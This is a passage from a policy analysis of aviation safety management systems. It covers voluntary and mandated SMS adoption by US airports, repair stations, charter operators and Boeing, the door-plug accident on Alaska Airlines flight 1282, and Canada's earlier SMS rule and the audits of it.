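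There are also no good groups to compare. Every US airline has had to have an SMS since March 2018. In March 2014 only six carriers were outside the pilot project, too few for a comparison even if they had resembled the rest. One could compare the airlines at level four with those at levels one and two, but the airlines that moved fastest may have been safer to begin with. Comparing countries looks more promising because they adopted SMS rules at different times, but they also differ in the age of their fleets, the terrain their airlines fly over and the strength of their regulators. It is hard to find a study of airlines that overcomes these problems and gives accident numbers before and after.

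Incident reports are a poor substitute for scarce accident data. An SMS encourages employees to report hazards, so a rising number of reports can mean that an airline is becoming more dangerous or that it is finding more of its existing hazards. The weight and balance errors at Southwest are a better kind of measure, because the airline audited a fixed share of its flights and counted errors of a fixed size. If the FAA collected a few such figures from every airline, it could see whether known hazards became rarer after an airline acted to control them, which would test the SMS more directly than waiting for crashes.

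## Airports, repair stations and charter operators

Most airlines built their systems knowing that Congress had ordered a rule. The FAA also invited other parts of the industry to volunteer, which had less reason to expect a requirement soon. The FAA proposed a rule for airports in October 2010 but gave no date for a final one. Repair stations, which maintain aircraft and their parts, had no proposed rule. Charter operators knew from 2010 that the FAA's advisory committee wanted them to follow the airlines, but they waited 14 years for a rule.

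### The airport studies

The FAA certifies about 545 airports under Part 139 of its regulations. These airports serve scheduled flights by aircraft with more than nine seats or unscheduled flights by aircraft with more than 30. Between 2008 and 2012, 31 of them, including Atlanta and Talladega, Alabama, joined at least one pilot study run by the FAA's Office of Airports.

Twenty-two airports, followed by nine smaller ones in a second round, each prepared a gap analysis, an SMS manual and an implementation plan. According to the National Academies Press, the smaller airports only had to prepare for an SMS, not put one into operation. Seattle-Tacoma, South Bend in Indiana and Concord in North Carolina then tested their plans in a proof-of-concept study. In an implementation study announced in December 2009, 14 airports applied safety risk management and safety assurance across their airfields.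 GAO counts three studies and others count four, because the planning ran in two rounds.

Federal grants paid for much of the planning. GAO found that 21 of the 22 airports in the larger round received one, while the FAA's *External SMS Efforts* page lists 20 grants among 26 airports. Airport Improvement's *SMS Pilot Programs Already Yielding Results* reports that South Bend spent nine months and $150,000 on its manual, with a consultant's help, and that a grant covered $100,000. The airport then received another $220,000 for the follow-up study. These were large sums for an airport with two part-time employees working on its SMS and no plans to hire more.

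An FAA team interviewed the airports in spring 2011. According to the FAA's *Airport Safety Management Systems (SMS) Pilot Studies* (2011), most airports thought the SMS had improved communication, training and hazard evaluation. They found the workload manageable, though many could not add staff, and they worried about the cost of implementing an SMS. Several had trouble seeing how an SMS differed from the inspections and emergency plans that Part 139 already required. South Bend expected to have to persuade people who thought an SMS was redundant.

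The interviews were informal, and most of the airports had received federal money for the work. The FAA acknowledged in 2023 that it had not evaluated the airports' safety records from before they joined. The studies are therefore useful evidence about what building an SMS at an airport involves, but they cannot show that it made any airport safer.

### How many airports carried on

The Airport Cooperative Research Program (ACRP) interviewed 26 of the 31 airports for a study published in 2012. No US airport had a complete SMS by then, but 18 of the 26 had begun to implement one. In April 2014, FAA officials estimated that nine of the country's largest airports were voluntarily implementing an SMS. The two figures may not be comparable, because the FAA estimate covered only the largest airports. Even 18 would be about 3 per cent of certificated airports.

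This was despite more federal help. In August 2013, the FAA made SMS software eligible for airport improvement grants. It never formally tracked how many airports had an SMS, but said that by 2021 it knew of many that had started one since 2016. Airport Improvement (2024), a trade magazine, lists participation in the early pilot programme among the strategies Sacramento International used to create its SMS.

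Airports that volunteered may have expected a mandate soon. During the early studies, Airport Improvement reported that some people thought airports would have to implement an SMS by 2012 at the latest. In December 2012, however, the FAA announced that it would revise its proposal and ask for comments again. An airport could then stop work with little risk, and might have had to redo some of it if it continued.

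### Hazard reports as public records

Airports also had a reason to hesitate that airlines did not. Public bodies such as states and cities own most certificated airports, so state public records laws apply to them. The 2012 law that limits what the FAA can release about an SMS does not bind those owners. A hazard report that would stay private at an airline might become a public record at an airport, as might any data an airline shared with the airport.

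An airport representative gave GAO an example of how SMS records could affect liability. FAA regulations allow pavement holes up to three inches deep. An employee might report a shallower hole through the SMS, and the airport might postpone the repair because the hole is legal and unlikely to affect a large aircraft. If the hole then contributed to an accident involving a small private aircraft, the airport would have a written record that it knew about the hole and chose to wait. It is uncertain how far the airport would be liable.

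FAA officials told GAO that a federal law overriding the state laws was not feasible, and some airports began asking their state legislatures for protection. The FAA's revised proposal (2016) suggested that an airport could use an outside company's servers and have the names of people who reported hazards removed before it received the reports. The FAA also argued that ignoring a known hazard generally increases the risk of a lawsuit with or without an SMS. That is true, but an SMS makes it more likely that someone has written the hazard down. A mandate would not remove this problem, but an airport without one could avoid it by not adopting an SMS.

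### From the 2010 proposal to the 2023 rule

The FAA published its October 2010 proposal, which covered every certificated airport, before the studies had finished. One commenter objected that the industry could hardly judge the proposal without the results. The FAA agreed to publish its interviews and extended the comment period to July 2011.

The revised proposal of July 2016 covered only 268 of the 544 airports then certificated. An airport was included if it was among the larger ones by passenger numbers, had more than 100,000 take-offs and landings a year, or was open to international traffic. The FAA estimated that covering all 544 would cost $471 million over ten years and bring benefits of $383 million, while covering 268 would cost $239 million and bring benefits of $371 million. The benefits fell only slightly because the excluded airports handled less than 2 per cent of passengers.

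By the FAA's figures, leaving out another 91 small international airports would have raised the net benefit from $132 million to $192 million. The agency kept them in because ICAO's standard covers airports with international traffic, and a foreign government might have stopped its airlines from flying to an airport without an SMS.

The cut in scope came from the comments and the cost estimates. The pilot studies had more influence on how an SMS would work at the airports that remained:

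- **Parking areas.** The FAA had traditionally regulated the runways and taxiways, but the pilot airports found it hard to apply an SMS only there, because aircraft and staff constantly move between them and the ramps where aircraft park. The FAA kept the ramps in the rule although more than 25 commenters questioned or opposed this. One operator of several airports said that it would have to renegotiate over 1,500 leases.
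- **Training.** The 2010 proposal seemed to require SMS training for everyone with access to the airfield. After the comments and the studies, the FAA limited full training to people with duties under the SMS, which it estimated at ten per large airport and three per small one. Everyone else would receive a short orientation on how to recognise and report hazards, perhaps through a brochure.
- **Manuals.** Pilot airports had rewritten their manuals many times as they learned. The FAA therefore decided to accept each manual instead of approving it, as it does with an airline's SMS.
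- **Deadlines.** The FAA used the studies to justify 12 months for an implementation plan and 24 months for a manual.

The studies were less useful for deciding how long a complete SMS would take, because none of the airports ACRP studied had finished one by 2012. The FAA's 2016 proposal allowed two years, which many commenters said was impossible. The final rule, *Airport Safety Management System* (2023), gave airports three years from the approval of their plans.

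The rule took effect on 24 April 2023, more than 12 years after the first proposal, and applies to about 265 airports. About 74 can ask for a waiver because the rule covers them only for their international traffic and they have no tenant that must have an SMS. The economic case had narrowed by then. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, the FAA expected benefits of $144 million over ten years and costs of $139 million, not including the cost of fixing hazards.

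| Why the rule covers the airport | Plan due | Complete SMS due, if the FAA takes 60 days to approve the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Large, medium or small hub | April 2024 | About June 2027 |
| At least 100,000 take-offs and landings a year | October 2024 | About December 2027 |
| International traffic | April 2025 | About June 2028 |

The requirement was still in force in July 2026, according to the eCFR's *Airport Safety Management System*. By October 2026, every airport on this original schedule should have submitted a plan, but the deadlines for a complete system were still ahead. As with the airlines, the FAA gave no automatic credit for earlier work. Airports that had volunteered also had to submit a plan, though they could base it on their old gap analysis.

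### Repair stations

Repair stations joined the same Flight Standards pilot project as the airlines, and the FAA measured them against the same four levels. In March 2014, 15 of more than 4,700 repair stations were taking part, and 13 of the 15 were at level one or two. The FAA did not track repair stations building an SMS outside the project, so the total may have been higher.

The number of participating repair stations may also have been lower than 15. GAO interviewed five that the FAA had listed as participants, and four of them had stopped work on their SMS or never started. If all four were among the 15, only 11 were left. One told GAO that the FAA had not answered its questions about changes in SMS policy or given feedback on its gap analysis. Another organisation in GAO's sample of 20 never began because the FAA did not follow up after an initial meeting. Five interviews are too few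 to show how common such neglect was, but these companies had been willing to do the work and lost contact with the FAA after it invited them to take part.

Repair stations had some commercial reasons to build an SMS. Flight Standards officials expected more interest once the airline rule was final, because an airline would have to consider the risks its contractors posed and might recognise a contractor's SMS. Some repair stations also worked in countries that were introducing their own SMS requirements. But a small workshop could wait until a customer or a foreign regulator asked for one.

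The FAA still does not require repair stations to have an SMS. Its *Safety Management System (SMS)* page lists them among the organisations that may join the SMS Voluntary Program, along with pilot schools, crop-spraying operators and companies that carry loads slung beneath helicopters.

### Charter and air tour operators

After the airline rule, the SMS Voluntary Program became the main route for operators that the rule did not cover, including the charter, commuter and air ambulance companies that fly under Part 135. A participant reaches "active conformance" when the FAA has accepted its system. The FAA tells prospective participants that an SMS can help them recruit staff, qualify for certain contracts and gain international recognition. The FAA's program page does not give the number of participants.

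On 26 April 2024, the FAA extended Part 5 to all Part 135 operators and to companies that sell air tours under a letter of authorization from the agency. The rule, *Safety Management Systems* (2024), also covers certain aircraft manufacturers, as Congress ordered in 2020. It widens the definition of a hazard to include objects as well as conditions, and to cover those that could foreseeably contribute to an incident, not only an accident.

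The FAA proposed giving existing charter and air tour operators 24 months to comply, but it extended this to 36, so their deadline is 28 May 2027. Companies that applied for a charter certificate after the rule took effect generally need an SMS before they can start flying. The FAA also exempted some single-pilot operators from parts of the rule, such as the confidential channel for reporting hazards to management, which is of little use to a pilot who runs a company alone.

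Existing operators submit a declaration that their SMS complies. They do not need the FAA to accept the system, but the FAA can check it afterwards. This spares the agency from reviewing every system at the deadline, which would have been a much larger job than reviewing about 90 airline plans. But it also gives the FAA less warning than the airlines' implementation plans did. A charter operator that has not sent a declaration in October 2026, less than eight months before the deadline, might be close to finishing or might not have started.

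The declaration also makes oversight depend more on inspectors' ability to recognise a weak SMS. The inspector general found in audits that some inspectors struggled with this even at large airlines, where teams oversaw a single company and the airline had specialist staff to explain its system.

Airlines and existing members of the voluntary programme had until 28 May 2025 to bring their systems into line with the revised Part 5. A charter operator that had already reached active conformance therefore had much less to do than one starting from nothing, which is the clearest advantage it gained from volunteering.

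### Why airlines volunteered and others mostly did not

| Group, spring 2014 | Number | Volunteers | Share | Prospect of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 121 carriers | 83 | 77 | 93% | Congress had ordered one |
| Certificated airports | 545 | About 9 of the largest | Under 2% | Proposed, then delayed for revision |
| Repair stations | Over 4,700 | 15 | 0.3% | No proposal |

The shares fall as the prospect of a rule becomes more distant. This fits the airlines' timing, since most joined after Congress had acted. The airports' experience suggests that a proposal alone has a much weaker effect than a statute. They had the text of a proposed rule from October 2010, but few were building an SMS more than three years later.

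Company size probably mattered too, because an SMS takes staff time that a small business may not have. But the airline figures show that small companies could take part. About a third of carriers had ten or fewer aircraft in 2012. If that was still true in 2014, there were about 28 such airlines, and at least 22 of them had joined the project, since only six carriers of any size were outside it. They had help, including free software, and knew they would have to do the work eventually. A ten-aircraft airline is a bigger organisation than many repair stations, though, so size could still have been an obstacle for the smallest businesses.

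The more likely a group was to face an SMS rule, the more attention it generally got from the FAA. Each airline had its own certificate management team. The FAA had about 40 inspectors for all 545 certificated airports, or roughly one for every 14. Repair stations shared some 4,000 Flight Standards inspectors with the airlines and many other certificate holders, and at least one repair station got no answer to its questions. Airports only partly fit this pattern, because those in the studies received grants, guidance and regular contact with the FAA. With that support, 31 airports planned an SMS, but none of those ACRP interviewed had a complete one by 2012.

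These causes are hard to separate because they influenced one another. The FAA concentrated on airlines partly because their rule was coming first, and airlines probably asked the agency for more help for the same reason. Airports differed from airlines in being publicly owned as well as in their prospects of regulation. The counts also measure different things. An airline that had only started its gap analysis counted as a volunteer, while the FAA's figure for airports was a rough estimate.

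Charter operators could provide a better test of why companies join voluntarily. The FAA proposed a rule for them in 2023 and finalised it in 2024, while the companies and their inspectors stayed largely the same. A sharp rise in the voluntary programme's monthly membership after the proposal would be good evidence that the expected rule drove participation. If membership had already been rising steadily for years, commercial reasons and help from the FAA would explain more of the growth.

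## Boeing's voluntary safety management system

Aircraft manufacturers had no firm prospect of an SMS rule for most of the voluntary period, and the FAA did not extend Part 5 to them until 2024. Boeing built an SMS anyway, and the FAA formally accepted it in December 2020. Three years later, a panel came off a nearly new Boeing 737 in flight because someone at the factory had closed it without its bolts. Together, the accident investigation and a review that Congress had already ordered give a more detailed account of how Boeing's SMS worked inside the company than the FAA or GAO gave for any airline in the pilot project.

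### The manufacturers' pilot project

The FAA's Aircraft Certification Service, which approves aircraft designs and oversees production, ran a pilot project for design and manufacturing firms from 2010 to 2012. The FAA picked 11 of the industry's roughly 3,000 such firms to cover a range of company sizes and products, whereas airlines and airports had volunteered for their projects. According to GAO, about six of the 11 were still working on an SMS in April 2014. Boeing and Honeywell, both participants, expected to finish by mid-2015.

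The FAA had set up a committee in October 2012 to study an SMS rule for manufacturers. A January 2014 plan called for the agency to propose the rule by January 2016 and finish it by June 2017, but in April 2014 an FAA official told GAO that the agency had not decided when to propose it. The FAA did not propose the rule until January 2023.

When the FAA asked the industry for its views on an SMS rule in 2009, Boeing replied that it embraced the principles of SMS but expected the benefits to its own safety and compliance to be small. It hoped that companies would adopt SMS voluntarily and make regulation unnecessary. It worried most that a rule might disrupt safety systems it thought already worked. The expert panel that Congress ordered quotes this reply in its 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. Boeing's wish to leave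 its existing systems alone also affected the SMS it later built.

### The 2015 settlement

In December 2015 Boeing and the FAA settled allegations about quality and certification lapses, which the FAA had documented in 13 enforcement reports. Boeing agreed to pay $12 million, adopt a plan for complying with regulations and audit the staff who carried out certification work on the FAA's behalf. Its commercial aircraft division had already written an SMS plan, and pledged to put it into effect "throughout the company's activities".

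This makes "voluntary" a doubtful description. Boeing had chosen to start work on an SMS and had written the plan itself, but after the settlement it could not abandon the plan without breaking an agreement with its regulator. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) describes the FAA as having required Boeing to create an SMS.

But the settlement gave the FAA much less to enforce than Part 5 did. The pledge, as the panel quotes it, has no completion date. No regulation listed what a manufacturer's SMS had to contain, so an inspector who found part of it missing could not cite a violation of an SMS rule. Boeing and the FAA still called the system voluntary, and the FAA oversaw it as such.

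Boeing missed its own mid-2015 target by years. In 2019, after two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, the company announced that it would expand an SMS that was still under development. Its board created a permanent safety committee, and the company launched Speak Up, an online portal where employees could report concerns confidentially. When the panel interviewed Boeing employees in 2023, they consistently described these steps as the start of the company's "Safety Journey", which suggests that the earlier work had made little impression on employees.

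### What the FAA accepted in 2020

The FAA's Aircraft Certification Service started its own voluntary SMS programme in 2017. It assessed manufacturers against either Part 5 or National Aerospace Standard 9927, which two trade associations of manufacturers wrote. In December 2020 the FAA accepted the SMS of Boeing's commercial aircraft division as meeting the intent of both documents and of ICAO's standard.

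The FAA's adviser on the project told the NTSB that the agency had accepted Boeing's system because it established the necessary processes and procedures. FAA staff had also watched Boeing carry them out, and the adviser thought the company had done well and was working toward a mature programme. But the system did not become operational until June 2021, and Boeing did not expect to integrate it fully into its production lines until 2025.

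| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Mid-2015 | Boeing's original target for completing its SMS |
| December 2015 | Boeing pledges in the settlement to put its SMS plan into effect |
| December 2020 | The FAA accepts the SMS |
| June 2021 | The SMS becomes operational |
| January 2024 | The door-plug accident |
| 2025 | Boeing's target for full integration on the production line |
| May 2027 | Deadline for Boeing to comply with Part 5 |

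When the FAA accepted Boeing's SMS, the company's factories had not yet reached level three of the airline pilot project's scale, a complete working SMS. Acceptance therefore showed that Boeing had designed a suitable system and could operate parts of it. An airline passenger who heard of the acceptance would probably have assumed that the system covered the factory floor.

### The expert panel's review

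Congress ordered the expert review in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, its response to the MAX crashes. The law required the panel to examine safety management at manufacturers that hold an organization designation authorization (ODA), under which the FAA delegates some of its certification work to a company's employees. More than 1,000 people at Boeing did such work. The panel included two NASA specialists in safety culture and human factors and several FAA employees, one of whom managed the FAA office that oversaw Boeing.

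The panel met from March 2023 to February 2024. It reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys by Boeing and two of its unions. It also interviewed more than 250 Boeing and FAA employees for at least an hour each. The Boeing interviews covered six sites and ranged from line workers to a board member.

Boeing's SMS procedures reflected the ICAO and FAA frameworks, but the panel thought that Boeing had written them mainly to satisfy those frameworks. Many employees could not explain what the SMS was for. The documents also kept changing, and when Boeing revised its main SMS manual between 2022 and 2023, it described the changes only as a "Major Rewrite". The company tracked how many people had completed SMS training but did not measure what they had learned.

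Boeing had put most of its effort into safety risk management and some into safety policy, and had not fully implemented the other components. It ran the SMS alongside its older safety processes to avoid disrupting them. The panel found that this confused employees, who could not tell the different sets of safety measures apart, and many doubted that the SMS would last. Boeing had detailed procedures for using the SMS on product safety decisions but none for working out which business decisions also affected safety.

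Employees also had little trust in the reporting channels. Boeing preferred them to use Speak Up, but they doubted that it was anonymous and mostly took concerns to their managers. The panel could not confirm that managers passed these concerns on, so a hazard reported to a manager might never enter the SMS. Employees who filed reports did not always learn the outcome. A manager who decided employees' pay and promotions could also investigate reports from the same part of the company, and some employees hesitated to report for fear of retaliation.

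The panel did find that Boeing had made its training more practical each year. A programme that trained "SMS champions" to explain the principles to their colleagues was also going well enough that the panel wanted it at every site.

The panel's report uses words like "many" and "a majority" without numbers, so it is hard to tell how widespread each problem was. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some of the interviewees beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The panel had also signed a non-disclosure agreement and could not publish Boeing's proprietary documents, so outsiders cannot check its reading of them. But the briefings are unlikely to have made employees sound less familiar with the SMS than they were, and the NTSB later got similar answers from a different group of workers.

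### How the door plug left the factory without its bolts

On 5 January 2024, Alaska Airlines flight 1282 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when the left door plug came off the aircraft. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an extra exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely with all 177 people on board.

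The NTSB traced the accident to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. In September 2023, workers there needed to repair damaged rivets next to the plug, and Boeing staff opened it to give them access, removing four bolts that stopped it from moving upward. Under Boeing's rules, whoever opened the plug should have created a removal record listing the work and inspections needed to restore the plug.

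Nobody created a removal record for the door plug. The most experienced member of the door team was on leave, and nobody from the team was on duty the next evening when someone closed the plug. A photograph that Boeing employees texted to one another that evening shows the plug closed, with no bolts in the three visible positions. Other workers then covered it with insulation and interior panels. The inspector who gave the final approval checked that the rivet paperwork was complete, but that paperwork did not mention the plug. The NTSB never established who had opened or closed the plug.

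The written instruction for removing parts was more than 50 pages long and gave more space to exceptions than to cases that required a record. Boeing had revised it substantially 11 times between 2013 and 2023. From 2018 to 2023 it came up in 16 compliance issues, nine that Boeing disclosed to the FAA and seven that the FAA raised. Employees had also filed Speak Up reports about it.

### What Boeing's SMS did about the hazard

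Boeing executives told the NTSB that an ineffective risk control should trigger a risk assessment under the SMS. The removal instruction was a control against this kind of error, and Boeing had years of evidence that it did not work. The company opened an assessment called "Removals" in June 2023, two years after the SMS became operational. The assessment was still open in September, when the workers opened the plug, and in January, when the plug came off.

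Boeing issued a revised instruction in June 2024, a year after opening the assessment. If the work would have taken about as long without an accident, Boeing would have had to start by September 2022 to finish before the workers opened the plug. The SMS had been operational for more than a year by then, so Boeing could have started that early. It is less certain that a clearer instruction would have prevented the mistake, since whoever opened the plug might not have read it.

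The SMS also missed a change in the workforce. Boeing lost many experienced employees after the MAX crashes and during the pandemic, and in 2022 it hired heavily to raise production. Many of the recruits had never worked in manufacturing. A manager estimated that a decade earlier nearly half of employees had more than ten years' experience, and that the share had since fallen to between 25 and 30 per cent. Boeing's senior vice president of quality was not aware of any assessment of the risks this created. Investigators interviewed five members of the door team. Four had less than two years' experience with 737 doors, and none of those four had ever opened a plug.

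Boeing assessed risks before it raised its production rate, but it concentrated on whether it had the parts and people to build aircraft faster. The NTSB thought that with a mature safety management system, Boeing would also have looked for hazards that could lead to an accident.

NTSB investigators interviewed 15 production workers, inspectors, front-line managers and contractors about the SMS, and none could say what it was. Most thought "safety culture" meant preventing injuries at work. Some said they were comfortable raising concerns with managers, but a few feared reprisals. Nobody reported pressure to do work beyond their abilities. The NTSB planned a wider survey but dropped it after a seven-week strike, because the answers would no longer have reflected conditions in September 2023. It therefore made no finding on Boeing's safety culture.

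The NTSB concluded that in the two years before workers built the aircraft, Boeing's SMS was "an immature program that lacked formal FAA oversight" and did not identify the risk in advance. Its press release, *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, called the system inadequate, but "immature" is more precise because the factory had not finished adopting the system.

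### What the FAA did not check

No FAA inspector had audited Boeing's SMS. None of the inspectors the NTSB interviewed had been trained to oversee one, and an FAA manager said the agency had no guidance for overseeing a programme that no regulation required. One inspector expected his team to start overseeing SMSs once the manufacturers' rule was final and the FAA had given them a policy. The expert panel had also been concerned about whether the FAA could oversee Boeing's SMS under the coming rule.

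The settlement had been in force for eight years by the time of the accident, so the FAA had a reason to check what Boeing had done to fulfill its pledge. Nothing in the accident report suggests that the FAA lacked the power to write guidance for its own inspectors. It seems to have treated the system's voluntary status mainly as a reason to wait. By contrast, once Part 5 covered the airlines, the FAA had to judge every carrier's SMS, though the inspector general later found that it often did this poorly.

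The FAA's ordinary oversight failed as well. Between October 2022 and September 2023, its inspectors completed 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged violations, none of which specifically mentioned the removal instruction. The FAA ranked factories by risk to decide how many audits each needed, but Boeing's size alone put its main factories in the highest category. The ranking could justify more audits, but it gave inspectors no guidance on where to look. The agency also normally destroyed its enforcement records after five years, which made a ten-year problem harder to detect.

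The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that the safety deficiencies "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA, according to CBS News.

### Replies and later steps

When the expert panel's report came out in February 2024, Boeing told Skift that it had taken important steps to encourage employees to speak up but had more work to do (*Boeing's Safety Culture Falls Short, FAA Expert Panel Says*). The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both (*Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024).

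After the accident, the FAA stopped Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production, put more inspectors in the factory and required a plan to fix the company's quality and safety management. Senior FAA officials began meeting with Boeing weekly to review its progress. The plan uses six measures, including the share of employees who are proficient at their jobs and the amount of unfinished work on aircraft leaving the factory. A poor result on any measure is supposed to trigger action through the SMS.

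Boeing also changed how it does production work. If key tasks are unfinished, an aircraft on the 737 line cannot move to the next position until staff assess the risk and plan how to control it. New members of the door team must do each task ten times under supervision, and only people with additional training can start a removal record. Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems designed a device that would hold the plug in place even without the bolts and stop workers from fitting the interior panels over an unsecured plug. In May 2025 they were still working toward certification. The device may prove more reliable than any of the procedural changes because it does not depend on someone remembering to fill in a record.

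In October 2024 the inspector general recommended that the FAA periodically evaluate Boeing's SMS and how it connects with the company's quality system. In June 2025 the NTSB asked the FAA to convene an independent panel on Boeing's safety culture. It also asked Boeing to revise its risk management to find the root causes of repeated violations and check whether its fixes have worked. OPB (2025) reported that Homendy credited Boeing's new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, with many safety improvements but thought the company needed to do more.

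### Did the accident have other causes?

A defender of Boeing's SMS could point out that the NTSB did not name the SMS in the probable cause. The board blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight of the removal process, and named the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing factor. Boeing's trouble with removals began years before the SMS existed. Its quality system, which FAA regulations did require, was supposed to catch a missing bolt. Boeing would have lost experienced workers in the pandemic whatever safety system it had.

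The mistake was also rare. Records show 62 openings or removals of door plugs on 28 aircraft since 2018, each with the proper paperwork. After the accident, inspectors found all the bolts in place on the 169 other Boeing 737-9s they fully checked. Even a good SMS might not have identified door plugs as a likely source of trouble.

These points are a good reason not to say that a weak SMS caused the accident, but they are less convincing as a defence of the SMS. Poor training, a confusing instruction and the loss of experienced workers are all conditions that safety risk management should examine. Boeing knew about each of them, and its hiring surge came after the SMS was operational. To be useful, the SMS had to get Boeing to fix a removal process that employees, auditors and the FAA had all complained about, but it did not have to predict a missing door plug.

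It is harder to say whether a rule would have changed the outcome. A statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee after the panel's report called for "a real SMS with teeth", in contrast to the settlement and the voluntary standards. A rule would probably have given Boeing a deadline and led the FAA to train its inspectors sooner. But the removal process was already subject to mandatory quality rules, and the FAA had accepted each of Boeing's unsuccessful attempts to fix it. An inspector with authority over the SMS would still have had to question the eleventh revision after the first ten had failed.

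## Canada, which required the system first

Transport Canada, the federal transport regulator, was the first civil aviation authority in the world to require an SMS by regulation. Canadian airlines had a legal deadline from 2005, while Boeing had none, and nor did US airlines during the pilot project. Canada is therefore the closest comparison for judging what the voluntary years in the US added.

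### Trials, then a rule in four phases

Canada had some practice with SMS before requiring it. Transport Canada announced in 1999 that it would move to oversight based on SMS. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Oversight of Air Transportation Safety* (2008), the department then ran pilot projects with airlines and small operators, which convinced it that companies would have to build their systems in phases.

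The regulations took effect on 31 May 2005 for airlines and the companies that maintained their aircraft. The 74 existing companies were exempt until September 2008, while any company that applied for a certificate after the regulations took effect needed an SMS from the start.

| Phase | What the company put in place | Progress by late 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An accountable executive, a gap analysis and an implementation plan | All 74 companies had finished |
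| 2 | A safety management plan, documentation and reactive safety processes | All 74 companies had finished |
| 3 | Proactive processes for identifying hazards | Transport Canada was reviewing submissions |
| 4 | Training, quality assurance and emergency preparedness | Due by 30 September 2008 |

The first three phases closely resemble the FAA's first three levels, but Canadian companies moved through them much faster. All 74 had finished phase two within two and a half years of the rule. Most airlines in the American pilot project, which set no dates, were still at level one or two after almost seven years, though many had joined late.

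The Canadian figure is weak evidence of quality. Inspectors checked that each company had the required processes, and Transport Canada did not plan to assess whether those processes worked until after phase four. The auditors examined 21 files from phase two and found that inspection teams had largely followed the procedures and made companies correct deficiencies. But most regional teams had told the department they needed more direction.

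### Training and reassigning inspectors

Most Canadian inspectors and engineers took an initial SMS course in 2004 and 2005. It covered the history of SMS, document management, safety oversight and how to use an assessment guide. Many took it long before they had an SMS to assess, which the auditors thought limited its value. Transport Canada held briefings later but planned no regular refresher training.

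The course also left some staff unsure about the future of their jobs. Inspectors heard that the department would move from technical specialists to systems auditors and analysts. In 2007 the department had to clarify that it would still need specialists.

Helping 74 companies through each phase took a great deal of inspectors' time, so Transport Canada supported moving staff away from traditional audits and inspections. Managers chose which inspections to postpone by judging each company's risk, and every region did this differently. The department did not measure how much traditional inspection it had given up. Over the previous five years, the number of inspectors and engineers had fallen by 8 per cent, to about 890, and nobody had worked out how many the new approach needed. About 15 per cent had not completed their initial training in risk management and enforcement, and another 15 per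 cent had missed refresher courses.

Transport Canada agreed with all the auditors' recommendations. At a parliamentary hearing that June (openparliament.ca), the department called the transition successful and pointed out that the audit did not question passenger safety. But the auditors had not examined how safe Canadian aviation was, so the audit is not evidence that it was safe or unsafe.

### The audit of 2012

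The Auditor General returned in 2012 to examine whether Transport Canada was managing the risks of overseeing civil aviation. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Chapter 5, Oversight of Civil Aviation* (2013) describes the results and the department's replies. The auditors thought the regulations, manuals and procedures were in good shape but found weaknesses in how staff used them.

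Transport Canada carried out only 67 per cent of its planned inspections. The Auditor General told Parliament that this was significant because the plans were supposed to cover only higher-risk companies and activities (House of Commons of Canada transcript). Inspectors had prepared an inspection plan in 35 per cent of the files the auditors reviewed, and they rarely planned which records to sample. Since 2008 the department had written a national staffing plan, but it still did not include the number of inspectors needed.

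A member of Parliament read out further findings, recorded on openparliament.ca. National policy called for every aviation company to be inspected each year, but about 70 per cent were not inspected in 2010–11. Transport Canada had assessed the standard risk indicators for the five very large airlines and their maintenance organisations, but had not often done so for the other 70 large companies or about 4,000 small ones. Without those assessments, it is hard to know whether it skipped the right inspections.

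In Transport Canada (2012), the transport minister ordered the department to carry out the recommendations by the end of 2013 and noted that accidents had declined while traffic grew. The department told the committee that 99.2 per cent of inspectors had completed training on its new surveillance procedures. It replaced the annual inspection target with intervals of one to five years, depending on risk, and dropped companies' financial health from its risk profiles because inspectors were generally not qualified to judge it.

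Transport Canada's internal *Follow-up Audit of Civil Aviation* (2016) later reviewed 61 inspection files. It found a sampling plan in 98 per cent and evidence of management review in 66 per cent, and concluded that the department had carried out 17 of 19 earlier recommendations. Some mandatory courses were still missing, and inspectors needed clearer guidance on sampling. Inspectors had improved how they planned and recorded their work, but the audit did not test whether they could tell a sound SMS from a weak one.

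### Was SMS displacing direct inspection?

Inspectors' representatives had raised this concern before either audit. The Canadian Federal Pilots Association, a union for government pilots, appeared before a parliamentary committee in February 2007. In 2011 a member of Parliament cited that appearance in a question recorded on openparliament.ca, asking how many SMS inspections Transport Canada had carried out, on which airlines, and what airlines had done about any violations.

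In response to the 2008 audit, *Sweeping condemnation of Transport Canada's approach to aviation safety* (Fredericks, 2008) accused the department of rushing to hand responsibility for safety to the airlines. After the 2012 audit, the Public Service Alliance of Canada's *Aviation safety* objected to gaps of up to five years between inspections. The union said Transport Canada was short of about 100 inspectors, partly because private companies paid more, and that the aviation safety programme faced permanent cuts of $5.9 million a year by 2015.

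Transport Canada answered that inspectors would still sample individual aircraft and records to confirm that a company's system worked. Its director general of civil aviation told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts that they still needed to "kick the tires occasionally". The 2008 audit had explained the change by saying that an inspector would assess whether a company had a system for keeping tyres inflated, and would check the tyres themselves only if necessary. An inspector who looked only at the maintenance records would have missed the American Airlines mechanic who signed for tyre pressure checks without using a gauge.

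Unions have an interest in more inspectors, but independent accident investigators reached a similar view. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (2014) reported that Transport Canada had failed to identify ineffective company processes and had struck the wrong balance between auditing processes and traditional inspection. The board's *TSB Recommendation A16-12* (2026) gives examples. Transport Canada had rated one operator as high risk and visited it often, but kept examining its systems and missed the unsafe practices that made an accident worse. At another high-risk operator, inspectors postponed further surveillance while waiting for the company to write acceptable plans for fixing its problems.

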